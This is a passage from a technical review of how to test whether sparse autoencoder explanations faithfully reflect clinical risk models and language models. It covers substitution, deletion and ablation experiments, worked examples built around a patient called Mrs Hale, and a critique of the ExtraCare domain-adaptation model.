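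The original model's loss can be bounded much more tightly without the SAE, at about 5.5 bits for Llama. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether the reconstruction preserves enough information to give any useful bound. The results depended heavily on the layer. The table shows how Llama behaved after substitution at four layers, and the bound that would remain with unlimited evaluation data.

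| Layer | KL divergence (bits) | Same most likely token | Limit with unlimited data (bits) | Below 17.0 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.05 | 0.8% | 26.3 | No |
| 16 | 5.93 | 18.1% | 17.05 | No, narrowly |
| 20 | 3.87 | 36.2% | 12.5 | Yes |
| 30 | 1.11 | 67.0% | 7.2 | Yes |

At layer 20 the certificate passes, even though the model's top token stays the same after substitution only about a third of the time. Passing is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, and the KL divergence and agreement rate are more informative. Some of the degradation may also come from keeping only 64 active features in an SAE designed for 192.

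Replacement worked less well at early layers because the reconstruction there was poorer and later layers amplified its errors. GPT-2 small showed much less difference between layers, so the pattern is not general.

Uniform guessing would be an even weaker standard for a rare clinical outcome. About 2.6% of the MIMIC-IV admissions that Sainsbury and colleagues used ended in death. Suppose a reconstruction erased every difference between patients, so that the model gave each of them a 2.6% risk and had an AUC of 0.5. Yet even if the original model predicted every death perfectly, the limit with unlimited data would be about 0.54 bits, well below the 1 bit for uniform guessing between two outcomes. A clinical version of the certificate would need a stricter baseline, such as the loss from giving everyone the average risk.

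### What a pass says about individual features

If predictions barely change after substitution, the whole sparse code and its dictionary together retain nearly all the information the predictor uses for those patients. This is a stronger result than a successful probe because the original head makes the prediction.

But the test depends only on v̂, so two dictionaries that produce the same v̂ get the same score. The two SAEs in the earlier example with three organ failures would both pass perfectly, though their explanations differ. The labels don't affect the score either. Swapping the labels "kidney failure" and "respiratory failure" on Mrs Hale's features would leave her predicted chance after substitution at 57%.

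Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested how much it matters which features are active by randomly reassigning activations to other features, while keeping the number and size of the activations the same. After this shuffling, the reconstructions raised the loss substantially more in all three language models. The activations therefore have to be paired with the right directions, but as they point out, a dictionary that nobody could interpret might be just as sensitive to shuffling.

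Getting evidence about particular features requires another intervention. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) measures the KL divergence after substitution, then sets the most active features to zero and measures how much the divergence increases.

### Substitution in clinical models

Post hoc SAEs did well in a substitution test on clinical text. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) studied a language model that reads hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a predecessor of MIMIC-IV, and assigns ICD codes. They fitted two SAEs with different sparsity penalties and fed the reconstructions to the rest of the model. On 8,750 test notes, the F1 scores for the assigned codes were 0.258 and 0.260 with the two SAEs, compared with 0.262 for the original model.

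So an SAE trained without the output can preserve almost all of a clinical model's measured performance. But F1 compares the model's codes with the correct ones, not with the codes it assigned before substitution. The codes assigned before and after substitution could differ for many patients and still score about the same.

There is less evidence on models of coded patient records. Sainsbury and colleagues replaced FlatASCEND's internal vectors with reconstructions in an experiment on editing features, but they do not report how this changed the model's ordinary predictions. They describe the substitution as adding about 10% reconstruction noise at every event. In their estimates of how a drug affects later test results, this produced noise of about ±0.43 in the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 means no association, so noise of that size could hide a substantial effect or make one appear where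 there is none. They reduced the noise to ±0.005 by keeping the original vector and adding only the change caused by the edit.

The sparse codes' lower mortality AUC on MIMIC-IV comes from a newly trained probe, so it cannot replace a substitution test. A proper test would compare FlatASCEND's own probabilities for the next event, and its predicted time until that event, before and after substitution. It should also compare longer generated histories. FlatASCEND generates events one at a time, each conditioned on those before it, so a small early error can change everything that follows.

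## Removing features or evidence and measuring the prediction

A substitution test scores a sparse code as a whole, but a clinician usually reads a shorter explanation that names a few features or a few entries in the record. One can check such an explanation by removing those features or entries and measuring how much the prediction changes.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let x be the record, r the part of it that an explanation cites, and P the probability that the model gives to the outcome it predicts. Then

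comprehensiveness = P(x) − P(x without r)

sufficiency = P(x) − P(r alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the cited evidence lowers the prediction. Its sufficiency score should be close to zero, because the cited evidence alone gives nearly the same prediction. Despite the name, a lower sufficiency score is better.

Suppose a model predicts a 62% chance of heart failure for Mrs Hale, and an explanation cites two of her five codes, acute kidney failure and acute respiratory failure. Without those two codes, the model predicts 34%, so comprehensiveness is 0.62 − 0.34 = 0.28. With only those two codes, it predicts 57%, so sufficiency is 0.62 − 0.57 = 0.05. These numbers mean little without a comparison. If removing hypertension and pneumonia instead lowers the prediction to 58%, then removing the cited codes lowers it seven times as much (0.28 against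 0.04).

An explanation that cites the whole record gets a perfect sufficiency score of zero and usually a high comprehensiveness score, so a fair comparison has to hold the amount of cited evidence fixed. Comprehensiveness can also be misleading when evidence is redundant. If a patient has both kidney failure and respiratory failure, and either is enough to raise the predicted risk to 62%, removing one doesn't change the prediction. An explanation that cites only kidney failure therefore has a comprehensiveness of zero, even though the model uses kidney failure.

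### Deleting events from intensive-care records

Yeo and colleagues ran the most extensive deletion test of a post hoc SAE on patient records. They trained five types of model on the first 48 hours of 28,626 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV. The models predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than seven days. They then froze each model and fitted their Temporal Island SAE to its internal vectors.

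These vectors form a grid with one row per time step and one column for each of about 135 clinical variables. Each cell with a measurement contains a vector. The SAE has 1,280 features. Each feature draws on at most five variables, helps reconstruct at most three, and is active in up to four time windows (the "islands" in the name). One feature, labelled "acute kidney injury with oliguria", combines blood urea nitrogen, creatinine and urine output. The SAE learns to reconstruct the grid, and its loss contains no prediction term.

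A second small network, the selector, then picks the features that explain each prediction. Its training does use the frozen model's output. It learns to choose features that reproduce the model's logit by themselves and whose removal moves the logit away from the predicted outcome. The variables and time windows of the chosen features determine a score for each recorded event, and the deletion test removes the highest-scoring events first.

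Yeo and colleagues deleted several different fractions of a patient's events, up to half the record, and averaged comprehensiveness across them. They replaced each deleted value with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable. The table shows the results for predicting death with HyMaTE, one of the five models. Integrated gradients and GradSHAP use the model's gradients to score events, while TimeSHAP estimates their importance by leaving out groups of events. The soft version of the SAE method gives features graded weights, while the hard version includes each feature fully or not at all.

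| Method | MIMIC-III, average comprehensiveness | MIMIC-III, sufficiency with 10% kept | MIMIC-IV, average comprehensiveness | MIMIC-IV, sufficiency with 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Island SAE, soft | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.120 | −0.007 |
| Temporal Island SAE, hard | 0.127 | 0.048 | 0.100 | −0.009 |
| Attention | 0.096 | 0.035 | 0.047 | 0.030 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.085 | 0.118 | 0.045 | 0.084 |
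| GradSHAP | 0.087 | 0.123 | 0.044 | 0.081 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.004 | 0.026 |
| Random choice | 0.003 | 0.064 | 0.001 | 0.045 |

On MIMIC-III, deleting the events the SAE selected changed the prediction about one and a half times as much as deleting the events attention ranked highest, and almost 50 times as much as deleting random events. Averaged over both databases and all three outcomes, the SAE had the highest comprehensiveness for four of the five models.

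The sufficiency results are weaker. On MIMIC-III, the soft version's top tenth of events preserved HyMaTE's prediction slightly less well than a random tenth did, and TimeSHAP, which did badly on comprehensiveness, preserved it best. A simpler transformer that the paper calls Discrete did well on MIMIC-III, with a comprehensiveness of 0.149 and a sufficiency of about zero. But on MIMIC-IV, keeping the SAE's top half of events changed Discrete's prediction by 0.029, while keeping a random half changed it by only 0.013. This is probably because a random half still contains some measurements of nearly everything, while the most influential events represent the patient unevenly.

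STraTS was the exception among the five models. The SAE's average comprehensiveness on it was 0.016, compared with 0.067 for integrated gradients. STraTS repeatedly averages each layer's output with its input, which makes the vectors in different cells more alike. After Yeo and colleagues replaced this averaging with a standard operation, the SAE's comprehensiveness for predicting death on MIMIC-III rose from 0.015 to 0.044, close to the 0.048 of integrated gradients. A post hoc SAE can therefore fail because of how the predictor arranges its information.

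Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with dismissing post hoc SAEs entirely. For four models, deleting the events that the explanations point to affected the prediction far more than deleting random events. That difference would not be expected if the explanations reflected the model's parameters and depended little on the patient's record. The SAE explanations' margin over other methods is less certain, because most of those methods expect regularly spaced data and Yeo and colleagues had to adapt them. They left out three methods whose adapted versions performed almost at random.

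### The dictionary and the selector

Much of the improvement comes from the selector. When Yeo and colleagues chose features by activation alone, average comprehensiveness for the Discrete model fell from 0.086 to 0.037, below attention (0.053) and integrated gradients (0.060). This fits the decoupling argument, and it means that simply listing a patient's most active features, as many SAE studies do, would have scored lower here than ordinary methods.

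But the dictionary also contributes to the deletion score. A selector trained directly on the model's raw vectors, without any SAE, scored only 0.038 for death prediction on MIMIC-III, compared with 0.149 for the full method. An ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.023 with its features ranked by activation and 0.155 with an adapted selector, which also needed information about which variable each event belonged to. A high deletion score therefore doesn't require the time windows and variable limits, which mainly make the features readable. In the ordinary SAE, the ten leading features for one patient were active in every patient, and their labels contradicted one another.

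Choosing among already trained features by their effect on the output can therefore repair much of the damage from separate training, without retraining the predictor or even the dictionary. Karvonen's short final stage of output-based training, described above, also suggests that much of this damage is repairable.

Yeo and colleagues also set some of the 64 features selected for each patient to zero, rebuilt the vectors from the rest and passed them to the original head. When they removed 26 of the 64 in order of importance, the predicted probability differed from the original by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 when they removed 26 in random order. Both figures include the error from reconstructing the vectors, but the difference between them comes from the ranking.

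The deletion scores were more stable than the features. Across three random starts, the Discrete model's comprehensiveness averaged 0.140, with a standard deviation of 0.006. Matched features usually shared at least two of their three main variables, but the correlation between their activation strengths across patients was only about 0.4.

### Passages in clinical-trial protocols

Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, applied the two measures to text, predicting from a clinical trial's registered protocol whether the trial would be completed or stopped early and how many participants it would enrol. An SAE fitted to the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied the features. Of 11,082 named features, 1,772 passed a check in which a second language model had to recognise each feature from its name alone.

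These explanations describe a new logistic regression on the sparse code, not Llama. The regression uses only whether each concept is present in the protocol, so each concept multiplies the odds of early termination by a fixed factor. For one rectal cancer trial, the five most influential concepts had factors of 1.25, 1.25, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.78, and all the others together had a factor of 1.92. Their product, 1.06, gives a 52% chance of termination. For each of the five concepts, the explanation quotes the passage where the concept was most active.

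Shen deleted the quoted passages, recomputed the prediction and compared the change with the effect of deleting random passages of similar length. In another test, Shen kept only the quoted passages. Both measures used absolute changes, so increases and decreases both counted. For comparison, two large language models made their own predictions and quoted their own evidence. The table gives results for 250 protocols per task, with changes in sample size on a logarithmic scale. A ratio above 1 means the quoted passages did better than random ones.

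| Task and predictor | Change, cited passages deleted | Change, random passages deleted | Deletion ratio | Keep-only ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, probe on sparse code | 0.133 | 0.051 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Completion, deepseek-v4-flash | 0.152 | 0.110 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Completion, GPT-5.6-terra | 0.109 | 0.091 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Sample size, probe on sparse code | 0.346 | 0.187 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Sample size, deepseek-v4-flash | 0.512 | 0.282 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
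| Sample size, GPT-5.6-terra | 0.442 | 0.244 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

On trial completion, the probe's explanations did clearly better by both ratios. Deepseek-v4-flash's prediction moved a lot whatever text was deleted, so without the random comparison its explanations would have appeared the most comprehensive. On sample size, the three sets of explanations scored about the same when the cited passages were deleted, and the probe's did worst when only those passages were kept.

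The probe had an advantage because its explanation lists the largest terms in its own formula, whereas a language model's stated reasons have no such link to its computation. Even so, the probe won only one of the two tasks. Its five listed concepts carried on average 38% of the total weight on the completion task and 52% on the sample size task. Many of these concepts were also active in other passages that were not deleted.

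These results support building a predictor on a post hoc sparse code for people who want explanations that are easy to check. Like the earlier probe results, they don't provide evidence about an existing risk model.

A passage can also pass the deletion test and still be a poor explanation, because deletion, like substitution, doesn't test whether the passage matches the concept's label. In the rectal cancer example, the concept "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites" came with the quotation "Limited legal capacity or legal incapacity".

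### Removing part of a word's vector

Deleting a whole word removes everything the model had stored at that position. Wu and colleagues had earlier used a more selective approach with AutoCodeDL, their method for explaining the diagnosis codes that a language model assigns to hospital notes. The model gives each word an attention score for each code, and these scores sometimes highlight words that look irrelevant, such as "and" for a wound infection code. One of the SAE features active at that "and" represented failure of wound healing, information the model had apparently stored there from the surrounding text.

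To test a feature, Wu and colleagues subtracted its contribution from the vector v at that word:

v_new = v − sᵢdᵢ

Here sᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ is its dictionary direction. The rest of v stays the same, including the part the SAE cannot reconstruct. The two measurements are the fall in the leading code's probability and the total change in the probabilities of all the other codes. If the explanation is precise, removing the feature should lower the leading code's probability a lot and change the others little.

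| What they removed | Drop in the leading code | Total change in other codes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features at highlighted words | 0.837 | 2.57 | 0.326 |
| Principal components at highlighted words | 0.834 | 2.63 | 0.318 |
| Highlighted words, whole vectors | 0.834 | 2.64 | 0.316 |
| Features from a random encoder at highlighted words | 0.845 | 387.90 | 0.002 |
| SAE features at all words | 0.878 | 183.53 | 0.005 |

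The random encoder did slightly better than the SAE on the drop in the leading code, which corresponds to comprehensiveness, but it did so by wrecking the model's other predictions as well. A model that predicts a single outcome has no other codes to reveal this damage, so a random control is even more necessary when such a model gets a high comprehensiveness score.

The SAE's ratio was the best in the table, but only about 3% better than the ratio from deleting whole words. Most of the precision came from using attention to select the words beforehand. The experiment shows that SAE features can carry the information that matters for a code, but it gives little evidence that they isolate it better than cruder methods.

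### Single features in language models

Researchers can test individual features more strictly in language models, where some features have an unambiguous meaning. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word and its variants. Deleting such a feature should make the model less likely to produce that word. They subtracted each feature's contribution wherever it was active and compared the effect with that of subtracting other features of similar strength.

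Deleting the features lowered the word's logit significantly more than deleting the comparison features did in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE. The effects were often small. In Gemma-2-2B, the average fall was at most 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and about 0.2 in the last quarter. Deletion changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of number features but only 13% of ordinary-noun features. Deletions in early layers disturbed the layers after them more than later deletions did.

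"Necessary" is also a strong word for features that the model can often do without. Cho and colleagues computed the word's rank directly from the edited vector at the same layer, before any later layer could compensate. With the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the word stayed within twice its original rank for 96–98% of features, compared with 62–71% for SAEs on the two Gemma-2 models. In those cases, the rest of the vector must still have contained enough information to identify the word.

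The LlamaScope figures come from different language models, so the SAE alone may not explain the gap. A closer comparison matched 627 features for the same words in two SAE families on the same Gemma models, and one family's features had larger effects on later layers. A feature's measured importance therefore depends partly on which SAE a researcher used. If deleting Mrs Hale's kidney feature left her prediction unchanged, the model might still be using information about kidney failure, carried by another feature or the reconstruction error.

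A feature that predicts a model's mistakes may not cause them. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for SAE features in two Gemma 3 models that were associated with wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They discarded features that mostly tracked the wording of the prompt, the topic or the letter of the answer. They then zeroed the remaining features, set them to their average activation or increased them, and measured the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest logit among the wrong answers.

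Features selected at the question and the answer options moved this gap more than random active features did and corrected more wrong answers, though corrections were rare. The same feature could push towards the right answer under one prompt and away from it when only the format or the order of the options changed. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the features reflect competition between answers in a particular context, not a general mechanism of error.

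They also adapted an existing method for finding features linked to hallucination. Its features predicted errors and caused larger shifts at the end of the prompt, yet 95.5% of them failed the check for formatting and content artefacts. So a feature can have a large effect on the output without meaning what its label suggests. In a clinical model, a feature might predict errors because it tracks how often staff measured something, and altering it could still change the risk score.

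### SHAP scores and deletion effects

Instead of deleting features one by one, one can give each a SHAP score. This method divides a prediction among its inputs by averaging the effect of adding each input in every possible order. For a linear head with weight vector g, and with features treated as independent, the two quantities for the logit are

SHAP score = (sᵢ − s̄ᵢ)(g·dᵢ)

deletion effect = sᵢ(g·dᵢ)

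where s̄ᵢ is the feature's average activation across patients. Mrs Hale's kidney feature has an activation of 0.9 and g·dᵢ is 1. If the average is 0.2, its SHAP score is 0.7 and its deletion effect is 0.9. A patient whose kidney feature is off gets a SHAP score of −0.2, because healthy kidneys make the risk lower than average. Setting that patient's feature to zero has no effect, since it is zero already. Replacing the feature with its average value would match the SHAP score in both cases.

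SHAP values and deletion effects can differ more when the prediction head is nonlinear. Suppose kidney failure or respiratory failure alone raises the logit by 1, and both together also raise it by only 1. For a patient with both, SHAP gives each feature 0.5 relative to a patient with neither. Deleting either feature alone leaves the logit unchanged, while deleting both lowers it by 1. These numbers are all correct, but a clinician who reads 0.5 as the effect of removing one feature would be mistaken.

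Selecting features by a computed score can also work poorly in practice. In the study by Yeo and colleagues, ranking features by gradient times activation gave an average comprehensiveness of 0.035 for the Discrete model, no better than ranking by activation alone and less than half the trained selector's result. Gradient times activation is not SHAP, but it has the same purpose.

### Edited records that no patient would have

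Deletion tests run the model on inputs unlike those it learned from. Doctors order tests because of a patient's condition, so a record with every lactate result deleted may look like that of a patient nobody was worried about. The prediction could fall for that reason rather than because the model relied on the lactate values.

Yeo and colleagues ran their tests in three ways, by deleting events, replacing each value with the variable's median in the training data, or replacing it with the patient's nearest other value. The table compares the soft version of their SAE method with the best of the other methods, averaged over both databases and all three outcomes.

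| Model | Nearest value: SAE / best other | Outright deletion: SAE / best other | Median value: SAE / best other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 0.086 / 0.063 | 0.197 / 0.191 | 0.092 / 0.100 |
| Discrete, pretrained | 0.076 / 0.054 | 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.071 / 0.086 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 / 0.062 | 0.118 / 0.143 | 0.099 / 0.098 |
| BAT | 0.043 / 0.037 | 0.074 / 0.100 | 0.038 / 0.071 |
| STraTS | 0.016 / 0.071 | 0.067 / 0.252 | 0.015 / 0.106 |

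The SAE beat the other methods for four of the five models when removed values were replaced with the nearest value, for two when they were deleted outright, and for one, by 0.001, when they were replaced with the median. Its advantage over other methods therefore depends on how values are removed. Its advantage over random choice is much better supported, since it held for all five models with the nearest value and with deletion, and for every model except STraTS with the median.

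Yeo and colleagues prefer to replace a result with the nearest value because this gives the most realistic records. But if a patient's creatinine stays at 3 mg/dL all day, replacing one result with its neighbour changes nothing, so a persistent sign of kidney failure will appear unimportant. Using the median instead can put a normal result between two severely abnormal ones. Replacing randomly chosen results with the median moved the Discrete model's predictions by 0.022, about ten times as much as using the nearest value. Retraining the model on edited records would make them resemble its training data, but the test would then apply to a different model.

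Editing features can create equally strange inputs. Wu and colleagues also raised single features to an activation of 50 in an otherwise blank note and counted the codes whose probability rose by at least 0.5. One of their two SAEs and a random encoder could each do this for 3,681 codes. The SAE did better only when they used the affected codes to identify the diagnosis a highlighted word stood for, with an accuracy of 0.89 against the random encoder's 0.26. A large enough edit in almost any direction can change a prediction, so the size of the change is not very informative unless the edit stays within the range that real patients produce.

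### Deleting an entry and deleting a feature

Deleting a diagnosis code makes the encoder recompute the whole representation, while deleting a feature removes only one component of v without changing the encoder's computation. The two tests can therefore give different results for the same patient.

Removing 584.9, the code for acute kidney failure, from Mrs Hale's record moves v only from (1.3, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.4), because the model still represents possible kidney trouble based on her pneumonia and respiratory failure. The logit becomes 0.9 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.1, and her predicted chance falls from 62% to 52%. Subtracting the kidney feature's contribution of 0.9 from the original logit, with the record unchanged, gives a logit of −0.4 and a predicted chance of 40%. Removing the code measures how much the prediction depends on that entry, while subtracting the contribution measures how much it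 depends on everything the model has represented along the kidney direction, wherever in the record it came from.

The result also depends on how a feature is deleted. Subtracting its contribution from v, as Wu and colleagues and Cho and colleagues do, leaves the reconstruction error in place. Rebuilding v from the remaining features, as Yeo and colleagues did in their feature test, discards that error too. For Mrs Hale, rebuilding gives a logit of −0.6 and a chance of 35%, and the extra five percentage points come from discarding the error, not from anything about her kidneys.

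Deleting entries from the patient's record tests the literal claim that post hoc explanations neglect the record, and the intensive-care results are evidence against that claim. Testing whether a named feature is a reason for the prediction requires deleting the feature, and there is much less clinical evidence of this kind. Hu and colleagues zero individual features in ExtraCare, but they do so to label them. A convincing test would delete both entries and features for the same patients. It would check, for example, that a kidney feature depends on the kidney entries and that deleting the feature lowers the prediction by more than deleting other features of similar strength does.

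## An SAE trained beside the predictor: the ExtraCare model

Hu and colleagues presented ExtraCare at ICML 2026. They built it mainly for domain adaptation, which aims to keep predictions accurate when a model moves from the hospitals that supplied its training data to other hospitals. An SAE is trained with the predictor as a side branch. It influences the encoder during training, and its features provide the explanations. ExtraCare is therefore a natural model for testing whether joint training makes explanations more faithful than post hoc fitting does.

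### Adapting a model to new hospitals

Hospitals treat different patients and differ in how they test and code, so a model trained in one region can do worse in another. Domain adaptation assumes that developers have records and outcomes from a source domain but only records from the target domain. For eICU, Hu and colleagues used hospitals in the Midwest as the target (their main text also includes the West) and the other regions as the source. For OCHIN, a database from a US network of community clinics, they used patients seen up to 2021 as the source and patients seen in 2022 and 2023 as the target.

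The encoder and head train on

label loss = prediction error on source patients + λ₁ × MMD

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how differently v is distributed in the two domains. Let k(a, b) be a similarity score that is near 1 for vectors close together and near 0 for vectors far apart. Then

MMD² = E k(v₁, v₂) + E k(v₁′, v₂′) − 2E k(v, v′)

where the primes mark target patients. The result is zero when the two distributions are the same, because pairs from one domain are then no more alike than mixed pairs. The encoder can lower this term by dropping from v whatever distinguishes the domains, such as a regional habit of coding hypertension at every visit.

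### The SAE, its metric and the residual

ExtraCare's SAE has tied weights, which means that the same matrix W computes the code and rebuilds the vector:

s = ReLU(Wv + b)

v̂ = Wᵀs

W has 256 rows of 128 numbers, and each row is one dictionary direction. The loss is the usual squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the activations. Tying the weights removes the reason researchers fix the length of dictionary columns, because shrinking W to lower the activations also shrinks the reconstruction.

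The matrix also defines a new way to measure lengths and angles:

M = WᵀW

⟨a, b⟩_M = aᵀMb = (Wa)·(Wb)

Two vectors are similar by this measure if W gives them similar feature scores before the bias and the ReLU. Directions close to many dictionary entries count for more than directions close to few. ExtraCare then splits v into a scaled copy of the reconstruction and a remainder z:

α = ⟨v, v̂⟩_M / (‖v̂‖²_M + ε)

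z = v − αv̂

α is the multiple of v̂ closest to v under the new measure, apart from the effect of the small constant ε, which prevents division by zero. Hu and colleagues call z the domain-specific residual. A small network, the domain classifier, uses z to predict whether the patient comes from the source or the target.

Training has three stages:

1. The encoder and head train on the label loss.
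2. The SAE joins them, and the reconstruction loss enters the total with a weight of 0.005.
3. The domain classifier joins, and its loss enters with a weight of 0.3.

The paper's implementation notes describe two phases instead: ten epochs with the label and reconstruction losses, then twenty with all three losses. The main text omits the SAE's weights from the parameters that change in the last stage, but the pseudocode includes them. If the pseudocode is right, the domain loss can alter the dictionary that the explanations come from.

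With a weight of 0.005, the reconstruction loss probably influences the encoder only weakly, though this depends on the size of each loss. The small weight matters much less for W, because only the reconstruction loss trains W during the second stage, and the Adam optimiser scales each parameter's steps by its recent gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor. So at this stage the SAE learns much as a post hoc SAE would, except that v keeps changing.

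### Mrs Hale's residual

Suppose Mrs Hale's SAE has tied weights. The rows of W are her three dictionary directions, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the biases are −0.4, −0.7 and 0. Her v = (1.3, 0.4) then gives s = (0.9, 0.4, 0) and v̂ = (1.14, 0.32), the same code and reconstruction as before. Multiplying out WᵀW gives a matrix with 1.72 and 1.28 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so with ε = 0

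⟨v, v̂⟩_M = 1.72 × 1.3 × 1.14 + 1.28 × 0.4 × 0.32 ≈ 2.713

‖v̂‖²_M = 1.72 × 1.14² + 1.28 × 0.32² ≈ 2.366

α ≈ 2.713 / 2.366 ≈ 1.146

αv̂ ≈ (1.307, 0.367)

z ≈ (−0.007, 0.033)

Here α is above 1 because the sparsity penalty had shrunk the reconstruction, and scaling it up corrects most of the resulting error. Feeding v̂ to the original prediction head lowered her predicted chance of heart failure from 62% to 57%. With αv̂, the logit is 0.49, compared with the original 0.5, and the predicted chance stays at 62%.

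But α is a single number for each patient, so it can only stretch or shrink v̂. Suppose the respiratory feature had not activated and the code was (0.9, 0, 0). Then v̂ = (0.9, 0), αv̂ = (1.3, 0) and z = (0, 0.4). Most of what respiratory failure contributed to v is now in the residual, which still adds 0.2 to the logit through the head.

The residual is thus the SAE's reconstruction error after the best rescaling. It is specific to a hospital only to the extent that the domain loss pushes hospital differences into it, because nothing in the formula itself does so, while the reconstruction loss pushes the residual towards zero.

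### Domain information in v and in z

Hu and colleagues argue that training moves domain information out of v and into z. In the limit they describe, the alignment term leaves almost no domain information in v, and the classifier identifies the domain from z almost perfectly.

Both cannot happen at once, because z is computed from v by the same formula for every patient. If the classifier is right 90% of the time from z, anyone who has v can compute z and run the classifier with the same accuracy. By the data processing inequality, v must contain at least as much information about the domain as z does. The paper presents its relations as informal rather than strict bounds, but this limit is impossible even as an informal claim.

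Training could also reach a weaker outcome, a compromise between the alignment and domain losses in which v keeps some information about the hospital, most of it in z and little in αv̂. That separation would be useful if the head used only αv̂, but in ExtraCare the head receives all of v.

### Accuracy

On eICU, the task was to predict every diagnosis at the patient's next visit. The score was F1 averaged over diagnoses, with common ones counting for more.

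| Version of the model | Weighted F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained on source hospitals, no adaptation | 61.09 |
| Alignment only, without the SAE and domain losses | 64.87 |
| Without the residual and the domain loss | 66.73 |
| Ordinary distances instead of M | 67.58 |
| Full ExtraCare | 68.61 |
| Trained directly on target hospitals | 69.72 |

ExtraCare closed most of the gap between the unadapted model and one trained on the target hospitals. About half of the gain came from alignment, which needs no SAE. The rest came with the SAE, the residual and the domain loss, so the side branch seems to improve the encoder. For heart failure, the AUC rose from 0.845 without adaptation to 0.919. ExtraCare beat the competing methods on nearly every measure, although one method had a slightly higher F1 for heart failure on eICU (79.83 against 79.64).

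None of this bears on faithfulness, because the prediction for a new patient is still p(v), which is computed without the SAE. Deleting the SAE after training, or giving its features random labels, would leave every score in the table unchanged.

The scores also somewhat overstate how well the model will do on new patients, because Hu and colleagues saved it after each epoch and kept the version with the highest F1 on the test set. This selection uses outcomes from the target hospitals, which are assumed to be unavailable in domain adaptation, so a hospital adopting ExtraCare could not choose its version this way. The selection is unlikely to explain the 7.5-point gain over the unadapted model, but it could explain part of the one-point difference between M and ordinary distances.

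### The published ablation

Hu and colleagues apply their labelling procedure, zeroing a feature and noting which diagnoses change by more than 0.05, to each patient's three most active features. They define the effect of feature k on diagnosis c as

Δ(c) = |q(s)(c) − q(s̃)(c)|

where s̃ is the code without feature k and q is what they call the diagnosis prediction head.

As written, this formula does not describe the deployed model, because the code s has 256 numbers and the head p takes a vector of 128. If q is a separate classifier trained on s, it is a probe, and its explanations are about the probe rather than the deployed model. Two other readings are more charitable.

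On one reading, the code goes through the dictionary first, so the comparison is between p(Wᵀs) and p(Wᵀs̃). The original head can accept these vectors, and the change comes from that head. But the change is then measured from the prediction for v̂ rather than the one the clinician received. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early study of SAEs in a one-layer language model, gives this reading some support, and ExtraCare's ablation follows that work. In that study, each feature's activation multiplies a direction in the model's own activation space, and later layers receive the result.

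The other reading is that ExtraCare subtracts the feature's contribution from the original vector and compares p(v) with p(v − s_k w_k), where w_k is the feature's row of W. Wu and colleagues use this procedure for hospital notes, and ExtraCare's paper cites their work. The procedure starts from the real prediction and leaves the residual in place. With a linear head, both charitable readings change the logit by the same amount, s_k(g·w_k). The changes in probability can still differ, because the two readings start from different points on the sigmoid curve.

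Even on these readings, the labels don't show whether a feature raises or lowers a code's probability. Wu and colleagues rank codes by how far their probability falls when a feature is removed, but ExtraCare uses the absolute change. A feature that lowers the predicted chance of depression could therefore get the label "depression" just as easily as one that raises it.

The fixed threshold also favours common diagnoses, because the same change in the logit moves a very low probability less. If removing a feature lowers every logit by 0.5, a diagnosis with a 25% chance falls by about 8 percentage points and is included in the label, while one with a 2% chance falls by about 1 point and is left out. A diagnosis with less than a 5% chance can never fall far enough to reach the threshold.

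The published case study fits this pattern. It covers two randomly chosen OCHIN patients with three features each, and most of the labels are anxiety and depressive disorders. The labels include hypertension, two anxiety codes and a depression code, which are four of the five most frequent codes in the processed OCHIN data. One feature combines hypertension with psychiatric diagnoses, which the paper plausibly attributes to how often the conditions occur together. But a random direction in v might also move these codes most, because they are common, and the case study includes no random directions for comparison.

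For each feature, Hu and colleagues also mark codes as sensitive or insensitive to the domain. The numerical effects on the domain prediction were unstable, so they rank the codes instead, and call the top five sensitive and the bottom five insensitive. This ranking always yields five sensitive codes, even if the feature has almost no effect on the domain prediction.

### The comparison with a regular SAE

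In another experiment, Hu and colleagues used primary care and family practice as the source and five kinds of specialised clinic as the targets: mental health, dental, internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, and school-based health centres. They compared ExtraCare's explanations with those from a regular SAE, SHAP and integrated gradients. Each method sorted the same number of diagnosis codes per patient into four groups, based on whether each code's effect on the prediction was high or low and whether its connection with the type of clinic was high or low.

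They checked the groups against two outside measures, which they call anchors. A code is relevant to a patient, with a score of 1, if it appears among the patient's past or future diagnoses, and otherwise it scores 0. The facility score measures how much more common a code is in the target clinics than in primary care:

D(c) = max(p_target − p_source, 0) / (p_target + p_source + ε)

A code recorded for 6% of target patients and 2% of source patients scores about 0.04 / 0.08 = 0.5. A code that is no more common in the target than in the source scores 0.

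| Measure | Regular SAE | ExtraCare | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-axis difference | 36% | 47% | Higher |
| Domain-axis difference | 40% | 42% | Higher |
| Calibration error | 37% | 32% | Lower |

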